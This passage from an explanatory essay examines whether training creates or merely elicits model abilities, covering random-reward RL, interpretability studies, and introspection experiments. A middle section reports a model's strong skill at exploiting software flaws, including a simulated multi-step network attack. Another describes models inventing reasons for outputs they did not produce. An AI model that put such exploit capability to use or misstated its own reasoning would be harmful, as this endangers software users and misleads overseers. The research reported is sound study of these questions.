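Training that rewards only single steps would be elicitation by anyone's standard. Yet a model that would have needed far more attempts at the 100-step task than any budget allows would now complete it once in 170 attempts, even though training never rewarded that task. This is creation on Li and Liu's definition. The distinction between elicitation and creation therefore depends on the size of the task considered, and a curriculum that moves from easy problems to hard ones could plausibly expand a model's abilities in this way. Real steps are not independent, however, and a model may fail to combine steps that it can do separately.

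### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards contain little information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that even random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewards that tended to favour wrong answers could also help.

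Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from coin-toss rewards to clipping, a rule that stops training from changing a token's probability too much in one update. The coin tosses alone would be expected to push each answer up as often as down, producing no trend. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, so clipping only blocks decreases, at 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping blocks both increases above 0.012 and decreases below 0.008. Because likely tokens are limited only in how far they can fall, random rewards can gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

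This model already tended to write out a computer program as part of its reasoning, without running it. Shao and colleagues found that it did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in over 90 per cent afterwards. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which suggests that spurious rewards can amplify a useful habit only where one already exists.

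Other researchers dispute both the explanation and the importance of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes surprising results on the Qwen2.5 models to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.60 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.80 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics exam.

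A weak baseline could also account for much of the gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, which is almost as much as random rewards raised it. The default prompt evidently left the model performing well below its ability, so a change that led it to answer in a better way looked like learning. A fair test of reinforcement learning would compare it with the best available prompt and with random rewards. By the figures in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding correct answers raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

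*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that the Qwen models may be contaminated but rejects clipping as the explanation. It argues that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

### What random rewards can reach

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a way to examine models. If each reward is an independent coin toss, it carries no information about which answers are right, so changing the answer key would not affect the training run. Any improvement must then come from the model and the prompts.

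They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from throughout its training. The test used artificially generated school arithmetic problems, so memorised questions cannot explain the results.

- After 34 billion tokens of text, neither correct nor random rewards helped.
- After 3,896 billion tokens, near the end of the main phase of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5 per cent by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3.
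- After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a shorter phase with more selective and task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5 per cent by an average of 26.8 points.

The eight runs behind the last average varied widely, and four of them, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, accounted for most of the gain. The effect also varied across twelve mid-training checkpoints, from an average loss of 11.8 points to the average gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but the averages are the better measure because picking the best run requires the answer key, which reintroduces the information that random rewards exclude.

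In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run rose above 23 per cent. Random tokens and random rewards cannot teach arithmetic, so the successful runs must have drawn on something the model had learned in earlier training. They acknowledge that the change may be shallow, such as a better way of turning existing predictions into answers.

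A checkpoint's current score also poorly predicted how much it could improve. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5 per cent, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent. Excess description length addresses a similar question by measuring how much information a model must absorb to improve.

Reinforcement learning can improve an ability without rewarding it, at least in some runs. But the abilities in these experiments were ordinary arithmetic and competition mathematics, and random rewards produced large gains in OLMo-2 only after its developers had added task-focused text to its training data. Pretraining had very probably already rewarded the underlying skills.

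### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and noted that what makes a model better at repairing weaknesses also makes it better at exploiting them.

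If they are right, this major ability was a by-product of training on other tasks. In their own tests on known faults in a web browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

Independent evidence confirms that the model improved, though by less on some measures. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish the whole simulation, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent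 interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI considers the model clearly better at exploiting known weaknesses but is uncertain whether it is better at finding new ones, because companies also began spending much more on looking for them.

Some people outside Anthropic suspect that the company trained the model on such tasks directly. The tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check success far more easily than anyone can achieve it, and open-source software provides plenty of practice material. Anthropic already had environments for training its models to write code, and it could have turned the cyber tests from its safety assessments into training tasks. The model also improved most in security, less in software engineering, and less still in most other areas. In recent years, a sharp rise in one skill has often followed targeted training on it.

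This case is circumstantial, because it shows that Anthropic could easily have trained on these tasks, not that it did. The uneven gains are also weaker evidence than they seem. Exploit tests are scored all or nothing, so a moderate improvement in the reliability of each step can produce many more complete successes, as in the table of long tasks. AISI's simulation shows the same pattern. The model completed 38 per cent more steps on average, but its complete runs rose from none to three in ten. The model's general abilities also improved unusually quickly. *Claude Mythos #3* discusses an index of general capability on which the model scores above the previous trend, and offers the model's larger size as a reason.

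Anthropic's statement is also narrower than some accounts suggest. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, reports that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks. Carlini and colleagues said that the company did not *explicitly* train the model to have *these capabilities*. A company could truthfully say this even if it had rewarded a model for repairing security faults, solving security puzzles as a small part of its programming tasks, or confirming that a reported fault was real. In each case, training would have rewarded much of the ability, so little of it would need a separate explanation.

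Anthropic could settle most of this by disclosing, to the public or to an auditor, which tasks it used in reinforcement learning and whether any of them rewarded finding, confirming or exploiting a security weakness. It would have to include the number of such tasks and their share of training, because a handful among millions means something different from a dedicated programme. It should also disclose fine-tuning examples and any decision to add security material to the pretraining text. An auditor could check all this without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

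Test scores from successive stages of training would also help. A rise in the cyber score while the model trained only on ordinary programming would support Anthropic's account, and a rise that coincided with the introduction of security tasks would count against it. The most direct test would be to train a smaller model twice by the same recipe, with and without security tasks. A smaller model might lack the ability in both cases, so not finding it in the model trained without security tasks would be less informative than finding it.

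### Telling the explanations apart

A gain outside the rewarded tasks is elicitation if the starting model could already perform the new task within a stated budget. Researchers can show this by sampling the starting model many times, improving the prompt, or training it with random rewards, but failure with these methods doesn't prove that the ability was absent. When a gain is elicitation, the ability came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning explains only why the model now uses it regularly.

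Improvement on an unrewarded task is transfer if the starting model could not do the task, the training record contains nothing close to it, and rewards for other tasks produced the improvement. The rewarded tasks must then have strengthened a skill that the new task also uses, such as carrying out many steps without a mistake. The reward explains why that skill improved, but a narrower method would have earned the same reward, so it is the inductive bias that explains why the model learned the skill in a form that works outside the rewarded tasks.

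If the training record does contain the task, or one very like it, then training rewarded the ability, which seemed to exceed the objective only because outsiders did not know what the objective was. This remains possible even when the score is high, and uneven gains across tasks are not enough to prove it. For Mythos Preview, the public evidence shows a real improvement but not whether it came from transfer or undisclosed training. The starting model's performance over many attempts is not public either, so some of the gain may be elicitation.

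## Can the inside of a model show whether an ability was selected?

Evidence about what training rewarded can come from training records or, for anyone with access to the weights, from the trained network itself. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, offers two tests. If training selected an ability because it lowered the loss, disabling the mechanism behind it should raise the loss on ordinary training text. If the ability is a by-product, its mechanism should consist of parts that lower the loss by performing other functions.

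### Switching parts off

For each token in a text, every layer of a network turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. In an ablation, researchers replace some activations with a fixed value, often their average over many texts, so that they carry no information about the current text. They then run the rest of the network and see what changes. Nanda and colleagues used this method to confirm that their network added numbers using five frequencies.

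Ablation can detect rewards far too small to see on a loss curve, provided that researchers measure the loss on the right tokens. In the earlier example, being able to multiply lowered the average loss across all tokens by only 6.9 millionths of a nat. But on tokens that are answers to multiplications, disabling the skill would raise the average loss by 6.9 nats. If researchers collected 1,000 of these tokens and their losses had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the standard error of the average would be about 0.06 nats.

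The result can be hard to interpret. If the parts that multiply also help the model read tables, disabling them will raise the loss on tables too, and the total rise won't show which use led training to build them. If the loss doesn't rise, another part of the network may have taken over. An ability can also remain after it stops lowering the loss. In the small network that Singh and colleagues studied, in-context learning lowered the loss early in training but not after the network had memorised the characters. Disabling it at the end of training would not have raised the loss, even though training had once rewarded it.

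It therefore helps to repeat the test on checkpoints from throughout training. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) did this with seven language models. They split the activations at a given layer into components, then looked for a small selection that could replace the full activations and leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. In the median case, 6.6 per cent of the components were enough, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Reproducing the activations themselves took 73 per cent. Finding information inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the network needs it for its predictions. However, the study scored only one token per sequence, so some of the other components may matter for predicting other tokens.

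### One circuit, many uses

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in many unrelated computations. To get around this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". The researchers can then use a method called circuit tracing to graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer for a given prompt.

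When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Because a graph is based on an imperfect substitute for the real model, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The team tested this one by suppressing the Texas features in the real model and activating those for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento". They obtained satisfying graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

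In one of these cases, the model adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimates the answer at about 92. The other looks up the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and indicates a result ending in 5. The model combines the two to get 95.

The same look-up feature is active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

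One would expect this reuse from a by-product, but also from a skill that training rewarded in several places. Suppose, using invented figures, that in every billion tokens the feature reduces the loss by 2 nats on each of 30,000 tokens in references and tables, and by 3 nats on each of 1,000 answers to written sums. The total reduction is 60,000 nats for references and tables and 3,000 for sums, so about 95 per cent of the benefit comes from references and tables. If the developers had removed every written sum from the training text, the feature would probably have developed anyway, and the ability to answer "36 + 59 =" would have been a pure by-product. With the sums left in, both uses push the same weights in the same direction, so examining the finished circuit cannot separate their contributions.

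Another circuit seems to go further beyond next-token prediction. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the team activated a word they chose at the line break, and in 70 per cent of cases the model wrote a line that ended with it. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

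People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict both the last word and the words leading up to it. Training on poems therefore rewards this planning. But the feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break, where it can hardly help predict the next word, "His".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a network might come to hold information about words further ahead in the text. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help with later predictions, even though it is useless for the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the computation that best serves the current prediction is also what later predictions need, so the network helps them without making the current one worse.

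The signals from later tokens that cause pre-caching appear as separate terms in the gradient. Write ℓ<sub>j</sub> for the loss at position j, and θ<sub>i</sub> for the weights as the network uses them at position i, although in practice they are the same weights everywhere. The gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i adjust the computation at each position to improve the prediction there, while those with j > i adjust it to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks by leaving out the j > i terms. A myopic network can still use what it computed at earlier positions, including breadcrumbs, but training never shapes the earlier computation for later use. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, measures how much pre-caching improves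 predictions.

They first invented a task that demands it. At each position n, the network receives a random number x<sub>n</sub> and a flag, and has to output

$$y_n=\begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if the flag is 1}\\[2pt] x_n & \text{if the flag is 0}\end{cases}$$

where the flag is 1 with probability p. The network has two layers. It can do the task easily if the first layer computes the sine of each number as it arrives and the second layer adds up the ten previous sines. Otherwise, the second layer has to work out ten sines and their sum all at once.

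| Loss after | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The losses in the table are divided by p. A network that always answers zero scores 1.26, so myopic training achieved little or nothing. Linear probes confirmed that the ordinary networks computed each sine in advance, even at p = 0.01, when there is a 90 per cent chance that a given sine will not be needed at any of the next ten positions.

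Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a network that could see only the current token. Access to earlier tokens therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 nats under ordinary training, and the myopic network achieved 94 per cent of that reduction from breadcrumbs alone.

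They also measured how much pre-caching worsens the current prediction. They trained another network that took its record of earlier tokens from the ordinary network, so that all of its own computation could go toward the current prediction. Its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary network's, so preparing for later tokens worsened the ordinary network's current predictions very little.

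The gap depends on the model and the text. In the experiment by Rofin and colleagues on children's stories, blocking the signals from later tokens raised the loss by 0.76 nats, over six times as much. Model size also seems to matter. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. But these models had already been through ordinary pretraining, and only a further round of training was myopic. The results therefore show how well an existing model performs after losing the signals from later tokens. A large model trained without those signals from the start might learn something different.

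Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding the numbers with zeros to a length of either five or ten. Predicting a padding zero requires no computation, but the ordinary network apparently used those positions to work on the answer. With the longer padding, its accuracy on five-digit problems rose to 99 per cent, while the myopic network's accuracy fell from 39 to 5 per cent. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead a network prepares depends on the task. On strings from an artificial grammar, the network's early computation held information mainly about the next few tokens, while on a path-finding task it held a good deal about much later tokens.

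Because the loss covers the whole text, the training objective is enough to explain why a model chooses a rhyme in advance, though this might surprise people who call it "just a next-token predictor". Myopic training removes one part of the training signal and leaves everything else unchanged, so it shows which part of the signal a computation depends on. Tracing the rhyme circuit could not show this.

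### Board positions and beliefs

Some networks develop an internal representation of something that never appears in their data. The best-known example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2023) by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player places a disc on an 8-by-8 board and turns over any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. The researchers didn't give the network the board or the rules, but after training on millions of games of random legal moves, it almost never predicted an illegal one.

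Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A small non-linear probe misread under 2 per cent of squares, but a linear one did much worse. They also altered the activations so that the probe read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using the information. In a follow-up the same year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it reads "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. These labels are more convenient because the network predicts moves for both sides in turn.

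Later work suggested that the network's internal model was less like a real board than it had first seemed. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the network works out its answer using many narrow rules, each covering a few squares and recent moves, rather than a compact procedure for turning over discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello model to output the whole board. The model made mistakes, but its wrong boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the right ones.

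That is the kind of error one would expect from the training objective. The loss depends on which moves are legal, so the objective rewards knowing a disc's position only if it affects which moves are legal now or later. A transformer also has access to the whole list of moves at every step, so it can recompute what it needs and doesn't have to maintain an accurate board between steps.

Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues made this relation between prediction and internal structure exact in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models, the kind of source that Xie and colleagues used in their theory of in-context learning. An ideal observer of such a source can't see its hidden state, but can hold a belief about it, which is a list b of the probabilities of each state. When token x appears,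 the observer updates the belief to

$$b'=\frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of the table T<sup>(x)</sup> is the probability of moving from one given state to another while producing x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For one of the sources, the possible beliefs form an intricate fractal in that triangle. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear map from the trained network's activations to the beliefs, and the points it produced reproduced the fractal.

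Another source shows why this structure goes beyond the next token. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. An observer who knows where each group starts makes the same prediction for the second bit whether the first was 0 or 1, since both values are equally likely. But the observer's beliefs about the next two bits taken together depend on the first, because after a 0 they must be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they must be 01 or 10. Shai and colleagues found that the network represented such differences in belief, in activations spread over several layers.

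As with pre-caching, the loss on later tokens rewards the distinction even though the loss on the next token doesn't. Training therefore rewards the beliefs, and they are surplus only in the sense that nobody named them. The evidence is weaker than for Othello in one respect, because a map fitted to the activations shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. Showing that would take an intervention.

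### Reports on internal states

It is much harder to see why training would reward a model for describing its own internal states correctly. Pretraining text is full of people's accounts of what they are thinking, but a model can predict these accounts without using any information about itself. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model's addition circuit used a different one, so the model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

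Any true report could also be an imitation that happens to be correct. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore changed a model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed too. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was about.

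Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and correctly named the injected word about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never falsely reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which is evidence against a general bias towards agreeing.

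Lindsey also tested for introspection that served a purpose. He inserted an unrelated word as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had injected the word's pattern before the inserted answer, the model more often claimed that the answer was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. Some models therefore seem to check an earlier internal state to decide whether an output was their own. Training may well have rewarded this kind of self-monitoring, because developers train models to resist users who falsely attribute statements to them. Training can't have rewarded detecting injected patterns unless it included injections.

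Lindsey doesn't claim to have found human-like self-awareness, and notes that the models still usually fail. Much of what they add, such as describing a thought as "intrusive" or like a whisper, could be invented. He also sets a demanding condition, that the model must represent the fact that it is having a thought and not merely be pulled towards a word. These experiments support that only indirectly.

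*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how Gemma3-27B, a model with public weights, detects an injected pattern. By default, "gate" features push the model towards answering no. An injected pattern activates some of a very large number of other features, called "evidence carriers", which together suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal level, undoing the suppression, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

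Many of these parts have obvious uses elsewhere. The gates tend to be active before or during negative answers to ordinary questions. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the injected word is "granite", and others to interjections and changes of direction in informal prose. The second test predicts this pattern for a by-product. Disabling the gates and measuring the loss on ordinary conversations would show how much they contribute there.

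The same researchers found that pretrained models claimed to detect injections about as often when there were none as when there were. In OLMo-3.1-32B, which has public checkpoints from each later stage of training, the ability appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The stage before it, supervised fine-tuning, only trains the model to imitate good answers. They also retrained the model in several ways on 5,000 pairs, starting from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning except where stated.

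| Training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate, in points |
|---|---|
| None (the starting checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO applied directly to the pretrained model | +8.4 |

A model that had only learned to answer no would score zero, so after DPO the answers must depend on whether there was an injection. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, since the ability remained when any one subject was removed and appeared to some degree after training on any single subject. The objective rewarded choosing better answers over worse ones, and training on it also produced the ability to detect injections. The improvement is modest, though, and it is still unclear why it requires a contrast between answers.

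Part of the ability existed before DPO. In Gemma, removing the activation pattern behind refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on words it had not been trained on, with no false positives. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that most of the capacity was already in the model after its normal training and that ordinary prompts fail to elicit it. The gating pattern was much weaker in the pretrained model, so later training seems to have both developed the mechanism and brought it into use.

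*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that reports draw on something more general. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how each internal pattern affects what the model will eventually say, averaged over many contexts. The J-space is the paper's name for the set of patterns that the model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic, the model can use what is in the J-space for many purposes. For instance, once "France" is active there, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary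 by two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

The lens selects patterns by their effect on the model's words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. More interestingly, the same patterns also carry the unspoken steps of its reasoning. Training on prediction plausibly favors this. A model that gets from Dallas to Texas without writing "Texas" will predict "Austin" better, and a common store that many computations can read would save it from learning a separate route for every question. The ablation test could check this by comparing the loss on each token of ordinary text with and without the J-space blocked. If the store helps prediction, blocking it should raise the loss mainly on words that depend on an unstated step.

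Such a result would show that training on prediction rewards the store, but not why models can answer questions about what is in it. That ability might come with the store, since its contents are already close to being put into words. It might come from preference training, as the detection of injected patterns did in OLMo. Reinforcement learning could also reward it indirectly, because a model that writes down its intermediate results correctly can use them in later steps. All three origins could produce the same circuit. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each kind of training, then test what each model can report about patterns they inject.
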